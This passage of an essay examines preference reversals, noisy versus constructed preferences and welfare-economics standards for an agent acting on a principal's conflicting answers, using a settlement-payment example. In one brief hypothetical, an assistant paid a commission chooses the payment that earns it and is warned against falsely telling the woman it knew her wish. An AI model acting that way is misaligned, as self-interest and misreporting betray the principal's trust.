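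Loomes and Pogrebna used the choices involving cash to estimate the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. These estimates mostly agreed with the direct choices between the bets. Only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. With the slider values, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. The average slider value for the $-bet was £18.32, while the average estimate from choices was £6.55.

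Few of these reversals were near-ties. Eighty-five people chose the P-bet all eight times but typically valued the $-bet at more than £12. Since the P-bet can pay at most £12, someone who prefers the $-bet to a certain £12 should also prefer it to the P-bet.

The slider values were also consistent. People who valued one $-bet highly tended to value another highly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that participants ranked in exactly the same order on both bets. But the correlation between people's slider values for the $-bet and the estimates from their own choices was only 0.17. People were consistent in how they chose and in how they valued bets, but neither predicted the other well.

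This is better evidence for construction than a single reversal, which could be a slip. Still, the participants evidently already cared about the chance of winning and the size of the prize. The share who chose the P-bet fell steadily from 97% to 43% as the $-bet's chance of winning rose from 10% to 40%, and 127 people took the P-bet every time they chose directly between the two main bets. The participants seem to have lacked a rate of exchange between chance and prize that held for both tasks, but a person can lack such a rate and still have firm preferences about many pairs of options.

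### Stable preferences and noisy answers

Perhaps people do have a rate of exchange but apply it unreliably. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always accepted when he could win 16 cents and never when he could win 7. For prizes in between, he sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize grew.

Random errors don't always cancel out, so they can produce reversals that mostly run in one direction. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example. Imagine 100 people who find the P-bet, the $-bet and a certain sum of cash equally good, but who are more erratic in choosing between the $-bet and cash than between the P-bet and cash. If the sum is made somewhat larger, each of them will still take the $-bet over the cash 27% of the time, but the P-bet over the cash only 7% of the time. They still choose each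 bet over the other half the time. The chance that someone picks the $-bet over the cash, the cash over the P-bet and the P-bet over the $-bet is therefore 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 3%. An experimenter would see far more circles in one direction, although nobody's underlying preferences are circular.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) analyze how errors can affect comparisons of choices with valuations. They assume that each person has one true value for a lottery, the amount of cash she finds exactly as good. She acts on that value plus a random error when she chooses between the lottery and cash, and she reports it plus another random error when she states a value. Errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but they may be larger in one task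 than the other.

Suppose the lottery is worth $10 to her and the alternative is $12 in cash. Her errors will make the lottery look better than the cash less than half the time. She will therefore take the cash in more than half of her choices and state a value below $12 for the lottery in more than half of her valuations. These two probabilities can differ widely, such as 0.95 and 0.55, if one task is noisier. But if her preference is stable, they must be on the same side of one half. The same condition applies when she compares two bets.

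A group's answers can diverge in a way that one person's can't, because a group mixes people with different preferences. Take 100 people, of whom 60 prefer a safe bet and 40 prefer a risky one. The table shows how many would favour the safe bet on average in each task:

| Task | Of the 60 who prefer the safe bet | Of the 40 who prefer the risky bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 70 |
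| Valuation | 60 × 0.55 = 33 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 37 |

Everyone meets the condition. People who prefer the safe bet favour it with a probability of 0.9 in choices and 0.55 in valuations, both above one half. The others favour it with a probability of 0.4 in choices and 0.1 in valuations, both below one half. Yet the safe bet wins by 70 to 30 in choices and loses by 37 to 63 in valuations, although nobody's preference has changed. The example needs an odd pattern of errors, in which people who prefer the safe bet are erratic when they state values and people who prefer the risky bet are erratic when they choose.

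O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments, most of them on preference reversals, and to 424 more from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. In 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, the safer option did better in choices than in valuations, as expected from the older literature. They then checked how many of these results were incompatible with stable preferences.

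Whether unstable answers rule out a stable preference depends on what one assumes about people's errors. O'Donoghue and colleagues' strictest assumptions are that errors are unrelated to preferences and that preferences spread evenly on either side of the average. The shares in the two groups must then fall on the same side of 50%, so stable preferences could not produce the 70% and 37% in the example. Even under these assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones. When they assumed only that errors are equally likely in either direction, the rejections fell to 3% and zero.

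A result that noise could have produced may still have another cause. Even the strictest version of the test accepts half of all possible pairs of shares, so many groups with unstable preferences would pass. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and ran a more powerful test on the newer data, which link each person's choices to her own valuations.

O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the 424 experiments into 84 groupings, each of which shared a valuation task but offered different amounts in the choice. They assumed that preferences and errors both follow a bell curve, and estimated people's average point of indifference once from their choices and once from their valuations. If preferences were stable, the two averages would be equal. The averages differed by more than chance would explain in 77% of the groupings with one estimation method and in 82% with another.

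However, choices looked more cautious than valuations in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a lottery that had two possible outcomes, and valuations tended to be more cautious when the lottery had three. Neither tended to be more cautious when people compared two lotteries.

These data don't fit stable preferences with bell-shaped noise or a simple theory in which naming a value always makes people bolder. The assumption of bell-shaped noise may partly explain the first mismatch, since the stated values were lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the average. The data also come from studies of other puzzles about risk, so the lack of an overall shift toward boldness or caution doesn't disprove the overpricing of long shots found in the classic experiments.

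For long shots, the 85 people who always chose the P-bet are stronger evidence. Someone who picks it eight times out of eight presumably has a probability of choosing it well above one half, but these people's typical valuations were higher for the $-bet. One person might do this by luck, but hardly 85 out of 184, so errors that are equally likely in either direction can't explain the pattern.

Lopsided errors might explain high prices for the $-bet. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that someone unsure of a bet's value has more room to name a high figure for a $-bet than for a P-bet. In this experiment, any value up to £50 for the $-bet is not obviously wrong, but nothing above £12 makes sense for the P-bet. On this account, people have a vague preference, and the task influences where their answer falls within its range. This is hard to distinguish from a modest version of the view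 that asking constructs preferences.

Faulty measurement can also make preferences look more changeable than they are. Earlier experiments suggested that researchers could change a person's apparent attitude to money by changing the other prizes on offer, perhaps because £200 seems better when it beats most of them. Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, in *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, reproduced the effect in experiments with 1,880 people. But they also found the effect in versions where that explanation predicted none, and saw no sign of it when they compared choices directly instead of fitting a model to them. Their simulations suggest that a slightly wrong model of choice can create the effect by itself.

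### Preferences that people discover

Charles Plott and David Grether tried to discredit preference reversals and failed. Plott later proposed another way to reconcile them with stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is that people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task. With enough practice and enough at stake, they work out what they want and choose accordingly. Early reversals would then be mistakes caused by inexperience.

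Some experiments fit this well. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who had reversed their preferences, buying and selling bets so that each round of trades cost the participant money. A few rounds removed most of the reversals. In 1996 James Cox and Grether had people bid for bets in repeated auctions with real payments and immediate feedback. The bidders reversed as usual at first, but after five rounds their bids mostly agreed with their choices.

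In a market where inconsistency loses money, people will learn to be consistent whether or not they had a ranking to discover. A player who keeps losing chips because she chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher can stop the losses by lowering her price for the $-bet or by choosing that bet instead. Either change makes her consistent, so her later consistency doesn't reveal which ranking she started with, if any.

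A better test is whether people who start with different valuations settle on the same one. If they are discovering their own preferences, other people's bids for a lottery should have little effect on their final valuation of it. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the previous round's price. This looks more like learning the going rate than learning what one wants. The people who priced unpleasant noises after an arbitrary first question also became consistent with themselves, but how high their prices were depended on that question.

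Plott's hypothesis may still hold for things people buy every week and can judge by using them. It is less useful to an agent whose principal must choose a surgical treatment or settle a lawsuit, because the principal won't get five rounds of practice. Even if practice would have revealed a preference, the agent has to act on the principal's unpracticed answers.

### Wording as evidence

An answer can also change because the person learns something from how the question is worded. Description invariance applies only to descriptions that convey the same information, and two statements of the same fact may convey different information if the listener considers why the speaker chose one of them. People are more likely to describe a treatment by its death rate when it kills more patients than other treatments do, and they tend to use positive wording for things they like. A patient whose doctor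 says that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation can reasonably guess that the doctor thinks well of it.

Defaults work in a similar way. People who favour organ donation are more likely to make donation the default, so someone filling in the form may treat the default as a recommendation. If the woman's assistant fills in $1,600 on her settlement form and asks whether she wants to change it, she may leave it because she thinks the assistant has looked into it. She could have settled values and be combining them with what she takes to be advice.

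Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this kind of explanation in 2014 with two job applicants much like the programmers in Hsee's experiment, one with better grades and the other with more experience. Participants saw either one applicant or both, then estimated how many programs a typical applicant had written. Their estimates varied widely with what they had seen. Sher and McKenzie gave these estimates to other people, each of whom judged a single applicant. The salaries these people offered showed the same reversal.

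The estimates were enough to produce the reversal, so the original participants may have kept the same values and changed only their beliefs about the job market. This agrees with Hsee's finding that a reversal over CD changers disappeared once shoppers knew the range of sound quality. In both cases, the principal had too little information and the way of asking accidentally supplied some, so an agent would be wrong to conclude that she had no preference.

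Inference can explain a gap between answers only where the question gives people something to infer from. The last two digits of a social security number carry no information about a keyboard, and people knew where the number came from. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants saw the full odds and prizes in both tasks.

### Preferences that settle with experience

Economists and psychologists might each be right at different stages of a person's life. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives the example of a man shopping for his first baby stroller. He notices that some are heavy, but he doesn't know whether weight is good because it makes a stroller stable or bad because it makes one hard to steer, so he constructs a preference in the shop. A mother who has pushed a heavy stroller for a year comes to the shop already knowing that she wants a light one.

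To study how people get from one stage to the other, Hoeffler and Ariely had 39 students make 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rate all six ovens in the study. Students picked an oven they later rated below another available option in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six. They also chose faster in the last six.

The improvement is real, but the students' early choices were not much better than chance, since someone who picked at random from three ovens would contradict her ratings about two-thirds of the time. The ratings also came last, so if a student's taste drifted throughout the session, her late choices would match the ratings better than her early ones even if her taste never settled.

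In another experiment, 84 students listened to annoying sounds that differed in loudness, length and the payment for hearing them. One group began with 20 easy choices, in which one sound was as loud and as long as the other but paid less, and another began with 20 choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 harder choices and rated the sounds. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that early practice with trade-offs made preferences more stable, though the total number of choices that contradicted the ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

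The difference in confidence was much clearer. Students who had begun with easy choices felt surer of their later choices than students who had begun with hard ones, although they were no more consistent. They seem to have mistaken the ease of the early choices for knowledge of their own tastes. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" may therefore learn more about how easy the earlier questions were than about whether the answer will last.

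Experience can also change a taste instead of settling it. Hoeffler and Ariely note that new beer drinkers usually like light, sweet beers, while longtime drinkers tend to like bitter ones. It seems just as likely that drinking beer gave them the taste for bitterness as that they discovered what they had liked all along, as Plott might say. A friend ordering for someone who has never tried beer would do better to choose one she will enjoy tonight than one she might like after years of drinking.

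### Telling the cases apart

Some answers reflect less of a preference than any of these explanations assume. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Answers to it given four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers given two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation would have been weaker over four years. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm view and that the rest answered almost at random. He called the near-random answers non-attitudes.

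Noise could explain the unstable answers in these surveys too. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that most respondents had stable views, which vague questions had measured badly. The case that people have no attitude at all is stronger when the subject of the question does not exist. In 1980 George Bishop and his colleagues reported that about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on it.

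A single answer doesn't reveal which kind it is. An agent can learn more by asking the same question again after a while, and then by asking an equivalent question in another form:

| Kind of answer | Same question again | Equivalent question | Where it is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | Same answer | Same answer | Familiar things, or options of which one is better in nearly every way |
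| Noisy preference | Answers vary but lean one way | Answers vary and lean the same way | Close calls between familiar options |
| Constructed preference | Often the same answer | Answers lean another way, in a predictable direction | Important, unfamiliar trade-offs, such as a choice of surgery |
| Non-attitude | Little relation to earlier answers | Little relation to earlier answers | Obscure policies and other matters the person has never considered |

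These tests can mislead. A person may repeat an answer only because she remembers it, which is why Loomes and Pogrebna scattered their repeated questions among many others. Someone with no view may follow a simple rule, such as taking whatever comes first, and look consistent until the order changes, so it helps to give her an easy way to say she has no view. Before an agent decides a preference is constructed, it should make sure the person had the same information both times she answered.

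One person can also fit two rows of the table. Most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants set the slider differently on different occasions, so their valuations were noisy, but they still valued the $-bet far more highly than their choices implied. The paid annotators who compare chatbot responses may well give all four kinds of answer in one afternoon.

Suppose the assistant asks the woman about her settlement once a week for two months, sometimes having her choose between the two payments and sometimes having her price each one. If her answers vary but mostly favour the $1,600 under both methods, she probably has a noisy preference for the earlier payment, and further questions will make it clearer. If she always picks the $1,600 when choosing and always puts the higher price on the $2,500, asking again won't resolve the conflict, because she already answers each question consistently.

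## Standards of fidelity when a person's answers conflict

The simplest rule for an agent is to follow its principal's latest answer. This rule lets people change their minds and requires no theory of what a preference is. But it would let the assistant decide what happens to the woman's settlement, because the outcome would depend on which of the two questions the assistant asked last.

As the disease problem showed, someone who wants a particular result can often get it without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. Even an agent with no such motive gets answers that depend on when it asks. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever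 time of day the snack was due.

Asking the woman which of the two questions she would rather answer doesn't help. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that a choice between ways of choosing is just another choice, made in its own circumstances.

The rule is easier to defend when the agent doesn't control the question. Infante and colleagues note that people who know their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices. Someone who takes the cake because it is at the front of the counter might be annoyed if a friend swapped it for fruit.

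### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel look for the part of a person's choices that doesn't conflict. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and by a frame, d, which covers things like the wording, the default and the time of day. C(X, d) stands for whatever the person would be willing to choose from X in that frame. They then define an unambiguous choice relation, written P*:

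x P* y if y is never in C(X, d) when X contains both x and y

In other words, she never picks y when she could have x, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer.

A casino player might choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. If the higher price counts as picking that bet, she picks each bet over the other in some frame, so P* doesn't rank them. A third bet has a 2/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 24. The P-bet has the same win and loss with much better odds, and the $-bet has the same odds with a bigger win and a smaller loss. If she never chooses the third bet over either of the others and always gives it the lowest price, P* ranks both of them above it. An agent that takes the third bet for her has failed her, however the conflict between the other two is resolved.

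Counting a price as a pick is an interpretation, because a price strictly shows only which sums of cash she would take instead of the bet. On that stricter reading, her answers conflict about the cash value of the $-bet, and the P-bet still ranks above the $-bet if she always picks the P-bet in a direct choice. An agent has to decide whether to count prices as picks before it can use the relation.

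P* can't be circular, even when a person's choices between pairs are. The stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If P* ranked the stamps the same way, any choice she made from all three would contradict it. Taking A when C is available makes C P* A false, taking B rules out A P* B, and taking C rules out B P* C. The same argument works for a circle of any length, as long as she would choose something from every set of options.

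P* need not be transitive. Suppose the collector takes A from the three but C when offered only A and C. Then A P* B and B P* C can both hold, but P* doesn't rank A and C. An agent can manage without transitivity because P* has no cycles. Any finite set therefore contains at least one option with nothing ranked above it, and the agent can pick from those.

If she would choose an option from a set in some frame, P* ranks nothing else in that set above it, so an agent that follows P* never treats her choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs. If another relation ranks x above y where P* doesn't, then in some frame she chooses y while x is available, and an agent that follows that relation would treat her choice as a mistake.

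The relation can be useful when options differ in price. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking about a low number and up to $56 after thinking about a high one, which are roughly the average offers in the anchoring experiment. Her agent should buy the keyboard at $10 and refuse it at $70. The agent lacks guidance only when the price is between $16 and $56.

### How much guidance remains

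Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how many options P* leaves at the top. They used an experiment in which 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu, and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The choices of about 53% of the students and all of the shoppers formed cycles. Yet P* left an average of only 1.32 options per menu for those students and 1.31 for the shoppers.

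The result for the shoppers is more impressive, because the students' menus were so small that a single plan made up about 42% of a menu on average. But the grocery records don't show what each person would choose from every set of options, and without that information P* sometimes contained cycles.

Neither dataset compares different kinds of question, because the students always chose from menus and the shoppers always bought goods. The results therefore provide little evidence about conflicts between choosing and pricing. If slider values count as picks, P* would not rank the two main bets for most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants.

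Adding frames can only remove rankings, since each new frame gives the person another chance to pick y over x. A careless slip removes a ranking just as a considered change of mind does. Bernheim and Rangel concede that a theory covering every conceivable situation might leave choice almost useless as a guide. They therefore allow the agent to exclude some choices, such as those in which the person was confused or manipulated, but want it to justify each exclusion openly.

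An agent could easily justify ignoring a choice the woman made after misreading the payment dates. Deciding which choice to follow is harder when someone plans on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday, but wants cake when the day comes. One adviser might trust Monday's choice because she made it away from temptation, while another might trust Tuesday's because she could properly appreciate the cake only when it was in front of her. Her choices alone can't show which adviser is right. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, an agent could keep both choices and accept that P* doesn't rank the two desserts.

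An agent can take any of the top options without overruling the principal, but it shouldn't treat them as equally good. Suppose the casino player holds the P-bet, and her agent swaps it for the $-bet because P* ranks neither above the other. The agent then swaps the $-bet for a version of the P-bet that pays one chip less. P* probably ranks neither of these above the other either, but she now has a plainly worse bet than she started with. The agent can avoid this by remembering which bets she has held and refusing any bet that ranks below one of them.

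The agent also needs a reason for its choice that doesn't come from its own interests. If a finance company pays the woman's assistant a commission on early settlements, an assistant free to choose either payment can choose the one that earns the commission. The assistant could favour whichever option is easier to undo, or show her the conflict and let her decide, though her decision could also depend on how the question was framed. If the form is due today and she can't be reached, the assistant can file for either payment, but it shouldn't tell her afterwards that it had worked out which one she wanted.

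### People who choose alike in every frame

To use P*, an agent has to know what the same person would choose in several frames, but an employer or a government usually sees each person answer only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what such an observer can still learn about a group from its consistent choosers, the people who would choose the same option in every frame.

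Suppose a company gives its employees one of two pension forms at random. When enrolment is the default, 90% enrol. When it isn't, 50% do. If nobody moves against the default, enrolling only when it takes effort to do so, the employees fall into three groups:

| Group | Share | Enrolment is the default | Enrolment is not the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrol | 50% | Enrol | Enrol |
| Follow the default | 40% | Enrol | Don't enrol |
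| Never enrol | 10% | Don't enrol | Don't enrol |

The 50% who enrol when enrolment is not the default would also enrol when it is. The 10% who opt out when enrolment is the default would also stay out when it is not. Together they are the 60% who choose consistently, and 83% of them (50/60) prefer enrolment.

This calculation also assumes that the default doesn't change how good the pension is for anyone, that the two groups of employees are alike apart from the form, and that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. The last assumption fails if people make the same mistake in both frames. For example, some employees may care too much about having cash now and turn down the pension whatever the default is.

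The share of all employees who want to be enrolled could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the employees who follow the default want it, to 90%, if all of them do. Averaging the two enrolment rates gives 70%, which assumes that half of them do.

If some people do move against the default, the data are even less informative. Up to 10% of the employees could be contrarians who enrol only when enrolment isn't the default. The share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment could then be from 83% to 100%, and the share of all employees who prefer it could be from 40% to 100%. At least half of all employees enrol whichever form is used, but possibly only 40% want to.

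To get a single figure for everyone, an observer needs to know how following the default relates to wanting the pension. If the two are unrelated, 83% of the followers want it as well. That is often doubtful, since people who stand to gain or lose a lot have more reason to override a default. The observer might instead assume that followers and consistent choosers want the same things only if they are in similar circumstances. Suppose half the employees expect to stay at the company and half expect to leave soon, with these invented enrolment rates:

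| Employees | Enrol by default | Enrol otherwise | Consistent choosers | Share of these who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to stay | 98% | 80% | 82% | 80/82 = 98% |
| Expect to leave | 82% | 20% | 38% | 20/38 = 53% |

The overall rates are still 90% and 50%, but the estimate for all employees is now the average of 98% and 53%, about 75%. This is below 83% because employees who expect to leave are less keen on the pension and make up a smaller share of the consistent choosers than of the workforce.

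Another method is to change how easily the default sways people without changing what they want, for example by giving some of them more time. Suppose the rates of 90% and 50% come from employees in a hurry, and unhurried employees enrol at 85% and 60%. Extra time then raises the share who always enrol from 50% to 60% and the share who never do from 10% to 15%. If time never makes anyone less consistent, two-thirds of the people it made consistent prefer enrolment. This gives the observer some evidence about people the default would otherwise sway.

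In real pension data, Goldin and Reck found that a large majority of consistent choosers preferred enrolment. They also found, under further assumptions they consider plausible, that most employees preferred it, though those likely to leave within two years were disproportionately against it.

These methods assume that everyone prefers one option to the other, including the people who follow the default. If those people have no preference until they see the form, there is no true figure between 50% and 90% to find, and the analysis can establish only the 83%. The figures also describe a group, so they don't reveal what any one employee prefers. Of every 90 employees enrolled by default, 50 would have enrolled anyway and 40 would not, but an assistant acting for one of them can't tell from his enrolment whether he is among the 50 or the 40.

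### Correcting the principal's mistakes

An agent could try to work out what its principal would have chosen without making mistakes, instead of looking for answers that don't conflict. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use a similar standard in their case for "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people towards better choices. They describe a bad decision as one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

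In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a quantitative way to do this. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to survey questions about risky treatments contradicted each other. The doctor fits a model to the patient's answers in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. She then removes both distortions and uses the corrected model to choose for him.

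Some mistakes are uncontroversial. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that buy electricity from an expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing, when a cheaper one sells the same thing. Facts could also resolve the conflict over the settlement. Waiting turns $1,600 into $2,500 over three and a half years, a return of about 13.6% a year. The woman should take the money early if she would use it to pay off a credit card that charges 20%, and wait if she would leave it in a savings account at 4%. Once her assistant points this out, her choice and her prices may well agree. But if she would spend the money on a holiday, she can't work out from the rate of return how much she minds waiting.

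Infante and colleagues object to purification in cases like the holiday, where no fact shows which answer is the mistake. In one experiment, students who owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while others, choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't make $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that preference purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how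 much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that describing people by utility functions neglects the possibility that some of their values can't be measured against each other.

Since SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, he is still drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't think of any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. If rationality is said to require ranking the two options, SuperReasoner can make up a ranking, but it would hardly show what Joe wanted all along.

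Defenders of purification deny that it needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which can be understood as reasoning well, from structural rationality, which can be understood as having attitudes that fit together. Purified preferences could then be the ones a person would have if her attitudes fitted together, with no need to suppose that a perfect reasoner inside her already holds them. But this doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because the woman could make her answers fit together either by choosing the $2,500 or by naming a lower price for it.

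*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a problem that affects even people who never contradict themselves. Suppose a man always splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he wouldn't be to blame. Asking him whether he wants this won't reveal it, because saying yes would make him responsible again. An agent that acts for him without asking could make him better off, but it can't learn this from his choices.

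### Why behaviour can't reveal the mistakes

To purify a person's choices, an agent has to know which of them are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the agent can't learn this from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

They divide a person into a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of her errors and biases. Her behaviour is then p(R). But for any behaviour and any R, some planner produces the behaviour from R. The simplest such planner ignores R and always produces that behaviour. So the woman could value anything and still give the answers she gave. An agent that assumes nothing about her planner can't limit the damage by being careful either,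 because whatever it does, some possible R makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out all such odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes R and p together, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any other. In one, the person values nothing and just happens to act as she does. In another, she values doing exactly what she does at each moment.

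Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour. The planner −p does with any R what p would do with −R. If p(R) is a woman's behaviour, then −p(−R) is the same behaviour, since the two minus signs cancel. A woman who likes money and is fairly good at getting it therefore acts exactly like one who hates money and is very bad at avoiding it. The second description is only slightly longer than the first.

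The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, and the mirror-image argument doesn't depend on it.

People recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, such as what a reasonable person is likely to want. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI system would need some too. For the settlement, one assumption might be that people attend too much to large sums when they name prices, which favours the $1,600. Another might be that they are too impatient when they choose, which favours the $2,500.

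Evidence about how a person thinks can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could follow her reasoning would know which she wanted.

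### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what a person asks for from what he wants. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done as he asked without really helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is to get box B.

Yudkowsky then extends the idea to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it came out. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents a later version of the proposal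 with much the same conditions.

Yudkowsky's cautions are useful even for an agent with one principal. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should go only as far as the friend would readily agree. If Fred, the friend in his example, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes. Fred comes from a society of hunter-gatherers, and if he spent years learning to design an AI, the one he designed would probably depend on how those years went. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Where spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and ask for help instead of guessing. He would also require much stronger evidence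 to act on an extrapolated "do this" than on an extrapolated "don't".

Armstrong has proposed a more modest extrapolation that uses one-step hypotheticals. Each is a brief event, such as a question from a friend, that would make someone consider an issue she might not otherwise have thought about. The AI would predict her immediate reaction to a vast number of these without putting her through them, so that no reaction could influence the next. Each reaction supplies a partial preference, which compares a few situations that differ in a few ways. The AI would group similar partial preferences, extend them to new cases and combine them into one utility function. It would also account for her views about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less impatient.

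Armstrong says the AI constructs the result, and he expects the predicted reactions to contradict one another when the phrasing changes. When a reader asked whether such hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, he replied that they do a bit of both, but that the pattern of contradictions is still informative.

That may be so, but someone has to decide how much each reaction counts. An AI that imagined asking the woman a thousand times to choose between her payments, and only ten times to price them, would probably favour the $1,600, or the $2,500 if the numbers were reversed. Her views about her own preferences could settle the conflict, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values also change with the order of the questions.

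### Whether reflection finds an answer or makes one

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described how he had resolved a conflict in his own preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Each can be written as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
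| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. These choices broke the rules of rational choice that he defended. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so they shouldn't affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, the two pairs are identical. When Savage laid out the tickets this way, he asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt he had corrected an error.

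Infante and colleagues think Savage had simply asked himself a third question and used the answer to overrule one of his first two. He could also have made his choices consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1. The new question again offered a guaranteed prize, which was probably what drew him to Gamble 1, and that may matter. When Slovic and Tversky put Allais's problem to other people in 1974, those people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

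One reply is that reflection sometimes finds an answer, and that an agent can check whether it has. Fred will want box B however he learns where the diamond is. If the woman thinks about her settlement starting with the wait, and on another day starting with the money, and chooses the same payment both times, that is some evidence that she already had a preference. The experiments on query theory give a reason to expect different results in harder cases, because the order in which people listed their reasons changed the values they reached.

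One can also accept that reflection constructs a preference and still give that preference more weight than an offhand answer. Savage had seen the conflict between his answers and could explain why he resolved it as he did. But his reflective answer then has authority because of how he reached it, so this standard applies to ways of asking as much as to answers.

Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could claim less. They don't object to what they call regularisation, which means making inconsistent answers consistent so that a theory can use them, without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker sometimes defend their method this way. They admit that even the existence of true preferences is controversial, but say they know of no better assumptions for decisions that can't wait. A doctor could use their method to choose a treatment, as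 long as she remembers that part of the ranking came from her theory and not from the patient.

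## Deciding for patients who left no settled answer

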